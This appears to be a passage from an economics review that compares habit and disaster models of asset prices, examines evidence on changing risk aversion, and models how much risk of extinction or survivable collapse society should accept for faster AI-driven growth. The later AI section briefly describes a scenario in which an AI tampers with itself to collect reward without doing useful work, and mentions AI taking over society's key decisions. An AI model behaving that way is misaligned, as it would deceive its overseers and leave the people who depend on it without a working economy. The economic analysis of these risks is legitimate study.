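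They estimated this process from American consumption data since 1958. The annual volatility of consumption growth is 0.9 percent in the calmest 1 percent of months and 1.6 percent in the most dangerous 1 percent, when more of the risk comes from large falls. The estimated process includes nothing like Barro's disasters. A quarter in which consumption falls by about 3.4 percent is about as likely as a catastrophic asteroid strike in a given year, by NASA's estimate.

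The model nevertheless produces a smirk, along with a realistic equity premium and volatility. Its variance premium, the extra amount investors pay to insure against volatile share prices, is too small, at 0.7 percent compared with 2 percent in the data. With bell-curve shocks, habit produces almost no variance premium, however risk averse people become. The skewed shocks also produce little when risk aversion is low.

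This makes option prices weaker evidence about the size of disasters. Du allowed only two kinds of bad news, ordinary small surprises and a sudden collapse, so the collapse had to explain the whole smirk. Bekaert and Engstrom's results suggest that a changing risk of recession, amplified by habit, can also explain much of the smirk. Their average curvature is about 55, so their model combines smaller shocks with greater risk aversion.

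Both models assume that share prices react at once. *Asset Pricing with the Awareness of New Priced Risks* (Heyerdahl-Larsen, Illeditsch and Sinagl, 2024) combines Menzly and colleagues' habit with crises that develop slowly. A crisis begins when people become aware of a new danger, such as a virus or a weakness in the mortgage market. Output is then expected to fall for a while and recover by growing faster than usual. The danger disappears once output returns to its earlier level.

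They chose the depth and length of the crisis to match American output around 2008. In their model, the premium that investors require for holding shares rises gradually and peaks when output is most uncertain, as market-based measures of it did at the time. In Du's model, the whole increase would come at once. But the newer model assumes a full recovery, which limits what we can learn from it about a lasting collapse.

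### The same option prices without habit

Seo and Wachter (2016) offer the main rival explanation in *Option prices in a model with stochastic disaster risk*. They use Wachter's model of a changing disaster probability, with parameters Wachter had chosen without using option prices.

Seo and Wachter studied three-month options from 1996 to 2012. In the data, implied volatility is 21 percent for at-the-money options and 24 percent for puts with a strike price 6 percent below the current price. With a constant probability of disaster, the model gives 11 and 20 percent, so implied volatility rises far too steeply as the strike price falls. Letting the probability vary raises the at-the-money figure to 20 percent and brings the slope close to the data. Share prices then move whenever the probability changes, which makes at-the-money options valuable even when no disaster occurs.

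They conclude that Barro's model failed to match option prices because it had too little volatility between disasters, not because its disasters were too large. Any realistic source of the missing volatility would flatten the smirk. In the draft, Du interprets the same failure as evidence that disasters must be smaller, but habit both made share prices more volatile in normal times and made them fall further in a disaster.

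The two models imply similar crashes in share prices. In Seo and Wachter's model, log dividends fall 2.6 times as much as log consumption, so an average disaster, which lowers consumption by 22 percent, lowers share prices by about 48 percent. In the first version of Du's model, a 17.6 percent fall in consumption lowers share prices by 56 percent. Option payoffs depend on the share index, so option prices are informative about crashes in that index. The fall in consumption we infer from a crash depends on whether we attribute the rest of the fall in share prices to dividends or to rising risk aversion.

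Option prices may be a poor guide even to the range of possible disasters. The historical distribution has many falls of 10 to 20 percent and a few above 50 percent. When Seo and Wachter replaced it with a smooth distribution centred on about 30 percent, option prices barely changed.

### What separates the two explanations

In Du's model, investors become more fearful when consumption is lower than expected, while in Seo and Wachter's they become more fearful when the risk of disaster rises. We can therefore look for periods when only one of these changes happened.

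The crash of 1987 is one such case. Benzoni, Collin-Dufresne and Goldstein (2010), in *Explaining Asset Pricing Puzzles Associated with the 1987 Market Crash*, point out that the smirk became permanently steeper although consumption hardly changed. A habit model with a constant risk of disaster doesn't predict this, because S would barely move without a fall in consumption. Seo and Wachter's model doesn't predict a permanent change either, because its probability of disaster drifts back to its average. Seo and Wachter leave the episode unexplained, but suggest that traders may have mispriced options before the crash. Benzoni and colleagues argue that the crash changed investors' beliefs about how likely further crashes were, which is closer to a theory of changing danger than to one of changing preferences.

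Heyerdahl-Larsen and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Tyler Muir, which found that the reward for bearing risk rises sharply in financial crises but only modestly in ordinary recessions and wars, although consumption falls most in wars. If past consumption drove risk aversion, wars should raise this reward the most. A changing probability of disaster is consistent with this pattern only if investors saw more danger ahead in a banking panic than in a war.

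Other evidence favours habit. Du used actual consumption from 1988 to 2005 to calculate how the smirk should have changed from month to month, and the results were positively related to the smirk in the market. The relationship was weaker after 1996, the period with better option data.

Bekaert and Engstrom's data suggest that the risk of very poor consumption changes over time. When option prices imply high volatility, consumption is more likely to be very poor in the next quarter. Changing risk aversion alone would not produce this connection, because it could raise option prices without making poor consumption more likely. In their model, changes in both risk and risk aversion contribute to the variance premium.

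Seo and Wachter also argue that their approach is simpler. Habit models explain the equity premium and the volatility of shares but need rare events added to explain options, whereas a single change to Barro's model explains all three. This argument is reasonable, although the change relies on an unobserved probability.

The choice between these two models affects the cost of a collapse less than the choice between rules for habit did. A sudden 17.6 percent fall in consumption multiplies marginal utility by 1.8 with Seo and Wachter's constant risk aversion of 3, and by 4.0 in Du's model. For a fall of one half, the factors are 8 and 20. The remaining disagreement is whether people become more risk averse when they lose consumption, which researchers can study directly by observing how households behave after a loss.

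## Do people become more risk averse when consumption falls?

People seem to become more risk averse in financial crises, but there is little evidence that falling consumption is the cause. Consumption has fallen most in wars, when the return that investors require on shares has hardly changed. After the 2008 crash, risk aversion rose about as much among Italian savers who had lost nothing as among everyone else. Studies of household investment disagree about whether wealth affects risk aversion, and the effects they find are much smaller than Campbell and Cochrane's model implies. In a rival theory, people resist small cuts in spending but reorganise their lives after large ones, which would make a collapse less painful than habit models suggest.

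### Crises, recessions and wars

Muir's *Financial Crises and Risk Premia* compares 67 financial crises with 209 other recessions and 24 wartime disasters, using data for 14 countries from 1870 to 2009. It dates crises by bank runs and bank failures, not by falls in share prices.

Muir used two measures of the reward for bearing risk, the dividend yield and the credit spread. The dividend yield is the inverse of the price–dividend ratio. High yields have usually been followed by high returns in later years, with little change in dividend growth. The credit spread is the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. The last column below gives the rise in expected returns that Muir calculated from Campbell and Cochrane's model.

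| Event | Fall in consumption | Rise in dividend yield | Rise in credit spread | Rise in expected return, habit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis | 8.0% | 25% | 66% | about 14 points |
| Other recession | 6.7% | 6% | 15% | about 9 points |
| Deep recession | 11.5% | 4% | 10% | about 20 points |
| War | 24.3% | 8% | 14% | about 35 points |

Deep recessions, in which consumption fell by more than 2 percent in the first year, are the most useful comparison for a habit model. Consumption fell further in them than in financial crises, but the dividend yield hardly moved. Changing the model's parameters can make risk aversion respond more or less strongly to consumption, but it cannot make risk aversion rise more in a crisis than in a deep recession or a war. Muir had already used the milder parameters that Campbell and Cochrane chose for their longer sample; their postwar parameters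 make expected returns about five times as sensitive to the surplus ratio.

Returns after the crises support Muir's reading of the dividend yield. Share prices fell by about 40 percent relative to their normal path, and investors recovered about half of that loss within a few years. Returns after other recessions and wars were not unusually high. In the 22 crises for which Muir had monthly data, about a third of the rise in the dividend yield came in the month of the banking panic and the month after.

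This timing suggests that the condition of banks and other financial firms matters. After heavy losses, they have less capital to bear risk, so they demand a higher return or sell assets to buyers who will pay less. Muir finds this explanation promising but does not claim to have proved it. Investors may have panicked first and caused the bank runs.

The wars are a problem for disaster models too. In those models only the risk of future disasters matters, so a war that has already begun could leave the equity premium unchanged if nobody expected worse to come. Muir replies that investors can usually see a major war approaching, and that consumption has not yet fallen when the war starts. Even when Muir took the highest dividend yield at any point in a five-year window, the yield rose 23 percent for wars, compared with 22 percent for windows chosen at random and 43 percent for financial crises.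 If investors had seen the high risk of disaster that Huang and colleagues estimate for both world wars, share prices should have been very low relative to dividends.

Defenders of both theories can object that the wartime data are limited. Only 15 of the wars have data on dividend yields, only five have data on credit spreads, and markets often closed in the countries that suffered most. However, consumption fell by 25 percent on average in the 15 wars with dividend yield data, so the sample still includes very large losses. Investors might also have expected dividends to recover after the war, which would keep the dividend yield low even if they required a high return. But returns should then have been high in later years, and on average they were not.

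Supporters of habit can also reply that people may lower their standards faster in a war because everyone around them is making the same sacrifice. This would explain why risk aversion stayed low, but it would also mean that habit falls quickly in the kind of collapse that the model treats as unbearable.

The other reply is that risk aversion may change for reasons unrelated to consumption. In *Risk, uncertainty, and asset prices*, Bekaert, Engstrom and Xing (2008) built a habit model in which the surplus ratio has shocks of its own, a setup called a "moody investor economy" in an earlier version of the model. They found that changes in risk aversion explain most of the movement in share prices relative to dividends. Such a model can allow for a sudden rise in risk aversion during a banking panic. But if moods cause most of the variation, we can learn little from share prices about how people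 would respond to a large loss of consumption.

### How households divide their savings

Household data allow a more direct test, because habit theory predicts how people should divide their savings between shares and safe assets. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2006), in *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, derive the prediction as follows:

- To be certain of covering a habit X in every future year, a person sets aside X/r in safe assets, where r is the safe interest rate.
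- The person invests the rest of their wealth as someone with CRRA utility would, putting a fixed fraction α* of it into shares.
- If W is wealth after this year's consumption, the share of wealth in risky assets is α*(1 − X/(rW)).

Suppose someone has $100,000, needs $50,000 of it to secure their habit and puts the rest into shares, so their risky share is 50 percent. If their wealth grows by 10 percent while their habit stays the same, they can put $60,000 of their $110,000 into shares, and the risky share rises to 54.5 percent. Under CRRA it would stay at 50 percent.

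Brunnermeier and Nagel looked for this effect in a survey that followed American families from 1984 to 2003. Among families that owned shares throughout, a 10 percent increase in wealth lowered a risky share of 50 percent to 49.87 percent. The estimate for the later years was also close to zero, but slightly positive. Families with large changes in wealth behaved no differently from those with small ones.

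One explanation is that people rarely adjust their investments. If they leave a windfall in the bank, their risky share falls, whatever their attitude to risk. Brunnermeier and Nagel found that families' risky shares changed by about three-quarters as much as they would have if the families had made no trades. They therefore checked whether families adjusted later, and found that 10 percent more wealth eventually raised a 50 percent risky share to at most 50.4 percent. Chiappori and Paiella also found support for CRRA in a 2011 study of Italian households, according to *Wealth Fluctuations and Risk Preferences* (Meeuwis, 2020).

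Calvet and Sodini (2014), in *Twin Picks*, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing twins. Richer people generally hold a larger share of their savings in stocks, but this could be because people who tolerate risk also tend to become rich. Twins share a family background and some or all of their genes, so comparing them removes much of the difference in risk tolerance. In 8,394 pairs of Swedish twins who both owned risky assets between 1999 and 2002, the share of financial wealth that a twin held in risky assets was typically about 2 percent higher if that twin had 10 percent more wealth, for example 51 percent instead of 50. The result was nearly the same for identical twins.

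Other details also fit habit theory. Wealth had a stronger effect on less wealthy households and on those with a higher habit, which Calvet and Sodini approximated by recent income. The result is more striking if future wages are safe. Wages then provide a reserve, so a CRRA investor with more financial wealth would choose a *lower* risky share, and habit must be strong enough to outweigh this effect.

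Calvet and Sodini's formula lets us estimate how strong the habit is. The average household had about $47,000 in financial wealth and $761,000 in expected future earnings. If those earnings were risk-free, the household would need about 95 percent of its total wealth to secure its habit, leaving a surplus of about 5 percent. This is close to Campbell and Cochrane's 5.7 percent, but it depends on the assumption about earnings. Actual earnings are risky, and a lower value for future earnings would imply a larger surplus.

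Meeuwis also points out that causation in the twin study may run the other way. Shares earn more than safe assets on average, so a twin who has always taken more risk is likely to be richer by middle age. Studies that follow the same household over time avoid this problem, but their results depend on which changes in wealth they use. Calvet and Sodini report that their earlier study of Swedish households with John Campbell found no positive effect when it used changes in wealth linked to income growth and inheritances, as Brunnermeier and Nagel had done, but did find one when it used changes caused by investment returns.

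Meeuwis had much more data, covering the retirement accounts of millions of Americans from 2006 to 2018. A permanent 10 percent rise in income increased the share of savings in equities by only 0.4 percent, or by 3 percent among investors who substantially changed their portfolios that year. After allowing for infrequent trading, Meeuwis estimated that the same rise in income reduces risk aversion by 1.7 percent.

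Campbell and Cochrane's preferences imply a much larger effect. If the person who consumes $50,000 could consume 10 percent more while everyone else's consumption stayed the same, their surplus would grow from $2,850 to $7,850 and curvature would fall 60 percent, from 35 to 14. An internal habit would eventually catch up with the person's higher income and reduce this difference, but Campbell and Cochrane's habit is external, so it would not.

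None of these studies directly tests what happens in a recession. Brunnermeier and Nagel removed changes that affected all households in a region in the same year, and the twin study compares people at the same date. Brunnermeier and Nagel also acknowledge that a model of a single typical consumer makes no definite prediction about individual families. Still, if losing wealth makes people much more risk averse, the effect should appear whether or not their neighbours lost wealth too.

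### Italian savers after the crash

*Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) surveyed clients of a large Italian bank in 2007 and 666 of them again in June 2009, so its data span the common shock of 2008. Interviewers asked what certain sum clients would accept instead of playing a game that paid either 10,000 euros or nothing, with equal chances. The gap between that sum and the game's expected value of 5,000 euros measures risk aversion.

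| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, all clients | €973 | €2,215 |
| Average gap, clients with no financial losses | €649 | €2,260 |
| Median gap, all clients | €1,000 | €3,500 |
| Clients unwilling to take any financial risk | 16% | 43% |

The game was hypothetical, but people's answers were related to how they invested. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, clients who reported greater unwillingness to take financial risks sold their risky assets more than twice as fast as other clients. Guiso and colleagues estimate that average risk aversion, weighted by wealth, almost doubled. They calculate that, in a simple model, a temporary doubling would be enough to halve share prices.

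Campbell and Cochrane's theory requires changes of this size, but the pattern across people does not fit it. Under the theory, clients without losses should not have become more risk averse. With an external habit, they might even have become less risk averse, because other people's lower consumption would gradually reduce the standard they compared themselves with. Fear of losing a job does not explain the change either, since pensioners and government employees became at least as cautious as others. However, the survey did not measure consumption, and some clients may have cut their spending without losing wealth.

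Guiso and colleagues suggest that fear was the cause, and tested whether fear alone could have this effect. Students who watched five minutes of a film in which a man is tortured then wanted about 27 percent more compensation for taking a gamble than students who had not seen it. The whole difference came from students who disliked horror films. The experiment cannot prove that bank clients reacted in the same way, but it shows that risk aversion can rise even when people have lost nothing. This also fits Muir's evidence, since a banking panic may frighten investors more than an ordinary recession does, even if consumption falls by a similar amount.

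### Habit in spending data

Another test is to look for habit in consumption itself. Many studies assume that habit equals a fraction h of earlier consumption, and estimate h from how spending changes over time. *Habit formation in consumption* (Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova, 2017) collected 597 estimates from 81 studies. The average was 0.4, but studies of whole economies averaged 0.6 and studies of households only 0.1. The gap was still 0.5 after controlling for 30 differences in data and method.

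These numbers greatly affect risk aversion. If consumption is steady, the surplus ratio is 1 − h, so curvature is γ/(1 − h). The next table uses γ = 2.

| Source of habit strength | h | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Average household study | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Average of all estimates | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Average whole-economy study | 0.6 | 5 |
| Campbell and Cochrane | 0.943 | 35 |

Even the estimates from whole economies imply much less risk aversion than Campbell and Cochrane's model. The comparison is imperfect because h usually refers to consumption in the previous quarter or year, while the habit in their model builds up over many years. Consumption growth in their model is also unpredictable, so a method that looks for habit in the pattern of growth could miss it.

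Some household studies do find strong habits. *Habit Formation and Keeping Up with the Joneses*, Enrichetta Ravina's study of American credit-card holders, estimates a habit strength of 0.503 for people's own past consumption and 0.290 for the consumption of people around them. Together these would imply a curvature of almost 10. An earlier version, *Habit Persistence and Keeping Up with the Joneses* (2007), reports that using only average spending from the same accounts would have shown no habit. Averaging can therefore hide habits, although across the studies Havranek and colleagues collected, those using aggregate data find stronger habits.

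Whole economies could also appear to have habits when individuals do not. Chetty and Szeidl's *Consumption Commitments and Habit Formation* shows how this can happen if households find it costly to change some of their spending.

### Small cuts and large ones

Rent, mortgage payments and school fees are hard to reduce quickly. Chetty and Szeidl call such spending "consumption commitments". Each household changes its commitments only occasionally, so total consumption responds slowly to news, much as it would if everyone had a habit based on past consumption.

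Commitments also make people more averse to moderate losses, because they have to take the whole loss out of the rest of their budget. Suppose someone spends $25,000 a year on housing and $25,000 on everything else, with γ = 2 for each. Moving to a cheaper home would cost the equivalent of $2,000 a year.

- A loss of $500 is 1 percent of total spending but 2 percent of the part that can change. Curvature is therefore 4, twice γ.
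- As income falls, other spending shrinks and curvature rises to about 5.
- Once income falls below about $41,000, moving is worth the cost. The person can then divide the loss between housing and other spending, and curvature drops to about 2.1.

| Fall in income | No commitments | Moving is impossible | Moving is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
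| 30% | 2.0 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 4.0 | infinite | 4.7 |

*Factor by which marginal utility rises*

Commitments work like a habit for small losses, but after a large loss a person who can move is hardly worse off than someone who had no commitments. By comparison, a fall of about 18 percent multiplies marginal utility by about 4 in Du's model and by at least 1,100 in Campbell and Cochrane's model with its postwar parameters. If people dislike recessions mainly because of commitments, it would be a mistake to use that dislike to estimate how much they would dislike a collapse.

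Choi, Jeon and Koo (2018), in *Duesenberry's Theory of Consumption*, reach a similar result with a different mechanism. In their model, people lose some utility whenever they change their consumption, so they keep it constant while their wealth stays within a wide range. The risk aversion inferred from their investments is highest when wealth is well inside this range and falls to the true γ at either edge, where they adjust their consumption. Choi and colleagues note that Chetty and Szeidl's later work also predicts that consumption responds sluggishly to moderate shocks but not to large ones.

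Choi and colleagues argue that their model can reconcile the household studies. In the model, people who become richer reduce their risky share near the lower edge and increase it near the upper edge. In their simulations, wealth and the risky share rise together when markets do well, but not when markets fall or fluctuate wildly. The studies fit this poorly, because Brunnermeier and Nagel found no positive effect between 1984 and 1999, when American shares did extremely well, while Calvet and Sodini found one in a period that included a severe fall in share prices.

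The evidence for commitments is also mixed. Calvet and Sodini found that wealth affects the risky share more in households with more housing and larger families, as expected if mortgages and children commit people to future spending. But Brunnermeier and Nagel, whose test applies to commitments as well as habits, found almost no effect. Adjustment costs don't explain Muir's results either. Choi and colleagues' model produces the highest apparent risk aversion in calm markets, but in the data the reward for bearing risk jumps in banking panics.

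Commitments may still matter more in a general collapse than the table suggests. A household can move to a cheaper home if someone else will take over its current one, but in a collapse most households would want to move at the same time. Society could not quickly exchange large houses for food or medicine, so the column in which moving is impossible may better describe what people would experience at first. Chetty and Szeidl show that commitments resemble habit when risks to individual households are large compared with risks to the whole economy, but in a collapse the opposite would be true.

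People also need time to learn to live on less. Choi and colleagues quote James Duesenberry's example of a man who permanently loses half his income. At first he spends much as he did before, but eventually he gives up some purchases and finds cheaper substitutes for others. The cost of a collapse would then depend on how long this adjustment takes, and on whether cheaper substitutes for basic goods still exist.

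## How do economists weigh AI growth against catastrophe without habits?

Most economists who ask how much risk to accept for faster AI growth use CRRA utility and assume that the danger is human extinction. With γ of 2 or more, they find that society should accept a risk of a few percent at most, unless AI also makes people live longer. The same utility function gives a very different answer for collapses that people survive, which have received much less attention. With γ = 2, people would accept a certain and permanent 18 percent fall in consumption if growth then rose from 1.89 to 10 percent a year.

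### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers a planner who chooses how long to run a powerful AI. In the example from the 2023 working paper, each year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that consumption then stays constant.

The planner's decision depends on the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

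v(c) = u(c) / (c · u′(c))

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as v(c) is below the ratio of growth to risk, which is 10 in this example. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is now about 6. To reproduce this figure, Jones sets the utility of death to zero and adds a constant ū to the utility of being alive. If today's consumption is 1, then:

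- **Log utility.** v = ū + ln c rises slowly, and reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years of AI, with a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.
- **γ = 2.** v = ūc − 1, with ū = 7, reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent. This takes 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent.
- **γ = 3.** The planner stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 percent.

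The planner is so cautious when γ = 2 because utility is then 7 − 1/c, which can never exceed 7. Utility is already 6 today, so even infinite consumption would add only one unit, while extinction would remove all six. Log utility has no upper limit, so a large enough gain in consumption can justify a large risk.

The one-in-three figure is sensitive to the model's assumptions, even with log utility. If AI carries a 2 percent risk each year, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, which is below today's v of 6, and the planner never turns the AI on. The example also assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the model to allow 2 percent growth without AI. In one case this shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer uses AI.

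Jones's second model includes ordinary growth. The planner decides once whether to adopt AI, which brings an immediate risk of extinction. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and by 10 percent with it. People discount the future by 1 percent a year and have a 1 percent chance of dying each year. With γ = 2:

- Lifetime utility without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325.
- With AI, it is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7.
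- The planner adopts AI if the extinction risk is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

The next table shows this cutoff for other cases. "Longer lives" means that AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
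| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

*Highest acceptable one-time risk of extinction*

A cautious planner values longer lives far more than wealth, because each additional year of life is worth as much as the last, while additional consumption soon adds very little. Longer lives also reverse the effect of patience. If lives stay the same length, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk, because extinction destroys more. But such a planner may accept an extinction risk of over 90 percent if AI halves the death rate, even with γ = 3.

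These high cutoffs depend on treating a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the extinction risk worse, which would justify lower cutoffs.

### What it is worth to be alive

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report much lower cutoffs. They study AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task and takes over the main decisions in society. If its goals conflict with human welfare, humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power, which they treat as equivalent. With a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent instead of 1.75 percent, the highest acceptable risk is 45 percent with log utility, 0.28 percent with γ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent with γ = 2.

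The last figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9 percent, although both use γ = 2. Most of the gap comes from how the two models value life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and by our calculation, all three of their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With γ = 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If we use Jones's value of life in their model and leave everything else unchanged, the cutoff rises from 0.001 percent to about 8 percent.

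Their estimates of willingness to pay are correspondingly large. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Growiec (2026) calculates that even with log utility, society would give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Society could give up this much because safe AI would bring very fast growth.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also calculates how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that someone will develop it anyway. Jones uses American policymakers' value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

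Jones's main example assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. The published chapter concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, without counting future generations.

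This argument depends on the catastrophe killing everyone. Under Jones's utility function with γ = 2, if consumption would otherwise stay constant, avoiding a 1 percent chance of extinction is worth 5.7 percent of consumption every year, while avoiding a 1 percent chance that consumption permanently halves is worth only 1 percent.

### Does going faster increase the danger?

Jones's planner faces a direct trade-off between growth and survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that this trade-off is often illusory. They define an existential catastrophe as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, so it can happen only once.

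In their first model, the yearly risk depends on the level of technology, and faster progress reduces the time society spends at each dangerous level. Suppose society must pass through a range of technologies that carries a 1 percent risk each year. The total risk is 39 percent if this takes 50 years and 22 percent if it takes 25. Stopping halfway would be worst, because the yearly risk would continue indefinitely.

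The argument works only if more advanced technology eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect this because richer societies will spend more on safety, as their people value their lives more and additional consumption less. But some risks come from developing a new technology, and going faster through a fixed series of dangerous experiments doesn't reduce the total risk.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes both kinds of risk in a model of rules for slowing down AI companies. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, which has a 75 percent probability if development proceeds at full speed. One policy that delays development to do more safety research lowers this probability to 8 percent, if the research is just productive enough to meet the model's safety limit. The policy also reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13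 percent. Gan reports risk and lost services separately, so the model doesn't determine how much risk is worth accepting.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) comes closest to modelling a survivable collapse. In its model, industries can adopt a technology that grows faster than the old one but might turn out to be harmful. After a disaster, some industries cannot switch back and suffer continuing damage, measured in lost goods. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that the technology is safe.

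In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful, half of the industries using it would be unable to switch back, and the damage is one to five times an industry's output. Under the best policy, adopting the technology everywhere takes about 40 years if it grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 percentage points faster. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage, and a short delay loses little compared with the value of the future. If the damage is smaller than an industry's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

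The planner in this model is risk neutral, so a lost dollar matters equally at any level of consumption. The example requires this assumption because the damage would exceed the economy's entire output if every industry had adopted the technology before the disaster. Net consumption would then be negative, and CRRA utility with γ = 2 has no sensible value there. The planner's caution comes entirely from the size of the damage and the chance to learn by waiting, so we can't use the model to study how risk aversion affects the decision.

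### Collapses that people survive

Growiec and Prettner also describe how AI might cause a collapse without necessarily killing everyone. An AI runs an automated economy and eventually stops working, perhaps because it has altered itself to receive its reward without doing anything useful. By then, it has replaced ordinary machines with factories and computers that people can neither operate nor maintain. People have to rebuild with their own labour, possibly starting from primitive technology and amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner say that whether this threatens humanity's existence depends on the state of the world when it happens. They don't calculate how much risk of a survivable collapse society should accept.

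Most people could also become poorer while the economy as a whole grows. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper that AI agents largely wrote from an economist's outline, models a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the share that goes to ordinary households. Their consumption falls by 25 percent, while the owners of private AI companies gain. The calculations below use average consumption, so this event would count as a gain.

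A survivable collapse differs from extinction in three ways that matter for these calculations. First, we don't need to know the value of being alive. People live in every outcome, so the constant ū adds the same amount to lifetime utility in each one and doesn't affect the choice. The large gap between Jones's cutoffs and those of Growiec and Prettner would mostly disappear.

The problem would return if we compared a collapse with extinction. In Jones's calibration with γ = 2, utility is negative when consumption is more than 86 percent below the current American level, or less than about $5,700 a year. With γ = 3, it is negative after a fall of more than 72 percent. The formula therefore implies that life below these levels is worse than death, although many people in poor countries live on that little. This is a good reason not to use it to compare very deep collapses with extinction.

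Growth can also resume after a collapse, and may even be faster than before. The damage then depends on whether the collapse destroys the source of growth as well as current consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a return to the technology of 1924 would also force the world to face the dangers of the past century again, including its nuclear standoffs.

Finally, collapses can happen more than once, like the disasters in Barro's model, where people would give up about 20 percent of GDP to eliminate the risk. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck's 2015 and 2021 papers study willingness to pay to avoid such catastrophes. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain, Martin and Pindyck treat each catastrophe as a proportional cut in consumption, or as something equally bad, so people would give up the same fraction of their consumption to avoid it whether they are rich or poor.

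For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that consumption immediately and permanently halves. With γ = 2, people would pay 9.1 percent of consumption every year to avoid this, whether they consume $5,000 or $50,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main reason to expect a safer future is that people become less willing to risk extinction as they get richer. That reason doesn't apply to collapses of this kind, because the percentage people would pay to avoid them stays the same.

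### The cutoff probability

We can now calculate the highest chance of a survivable collapse that people should accept. Suppose they can choose between slow growth with no risk and fast growth with a probability p of an immediate, permanent fall in consumption. After the fall, consumption still grows at the fast rate.

Let V0 be lifetime utility under slow growth and V1 lifetime utility under fast growth without a collapse. Both are negative when γ is above one and we leave out the constant ū. A collapse multiplies V1 by K, which is greater than one, and so makes it more negative. Then:

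- Expected utility under fast growth is (1 − p)V1 + pKV1.
- People prefer fast growth if this is greater than V0.
- Dividing both sides by V1, which is negative, reverses the inequality: 1 + p(K − 1) < V0/V1.

The cutoff probability is therefore:

p = (V0/V1 − 1) / (K − 1)

With CRRA utility, if consumption falls by a fraction b, then K = (1 − b)^(1−γ), which equals 1/(1 − b) when γ = 2. The initial level of consumption cancels out.

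We can use Campbell and Cochrane's values of γ = 2, δ = 0.89 and slow growth of 1.89 percent, without their habit. Let fast growth be 10 percent a year, and measure both rates in log points. Each year's utility is then −1/C, and adding up the discounted years gives:

- V0 = −1/(1 − 0.89 × e^(−0.0189)) = −7.90
- V1 = −1/(1 − 0.89 × e^(−0.10)) = −5.14
- V0/V1 = 1.54

An 18 percent fall makes K equal to 1.22, and the formula gives 0.54/0.22, or about 2.4. A probability can't exceed one, so people would choose fast growth even if the collapse were certain. Someone's consumption would fall from $50,000 to about $41,000 but catch up with the slow path in two and a half years. After ten years, it would be about $111,000, compared with $60,000 under slow growth.

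People would accept any certain fall of up to 35 percent. The cutoff would be as low as 10 percent only if consumption fell by about 84 percent, more than in any disaster that Barro and Ursúa recorded. The next table also shows what happens when we change one assumption at a time.

| Permanent fall in consumption | Main case | Growth returns to 1.89% after a collapse | More patient, δ = 0.98 | More risk averse, γ = 4 |
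|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | certain | 61% | certain | certain |
| 30% | certain | 45% | certain | 60% |
| 50% | 54% | 26% | certain | 16% |
| 71% | 22% | 12% | 80% | 2.9% |
| 84% | 10% | 6% | 37% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.8% | 1.8% | 10% | 0.01% |

*Highest acceptable probability of collapse; "certain" means that people would accept the collapse even if it were sure to happen*

Risk aversion matters most for deep collapses. With Barro's risk aversion of γ = 4, people would accept only a 2.9 percent chance of a 71 percent fall, as large as Russia's, but they would still accept an 18 percent fall that was certain to happen.

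More patient people accept more risk, which is the opposite of Jones's result for extinction when lives stay the same length. This is because fast growth, even after a collapse, eventually makes people richer than slow growth would have, and patient people care more about those later years. A δ of 0.98 is close to Jones's combined rate for discounting and mortality. It is also more plausible than 0.89 in a model without habits, where 0.89 would imply interest rates of about 15 percent.

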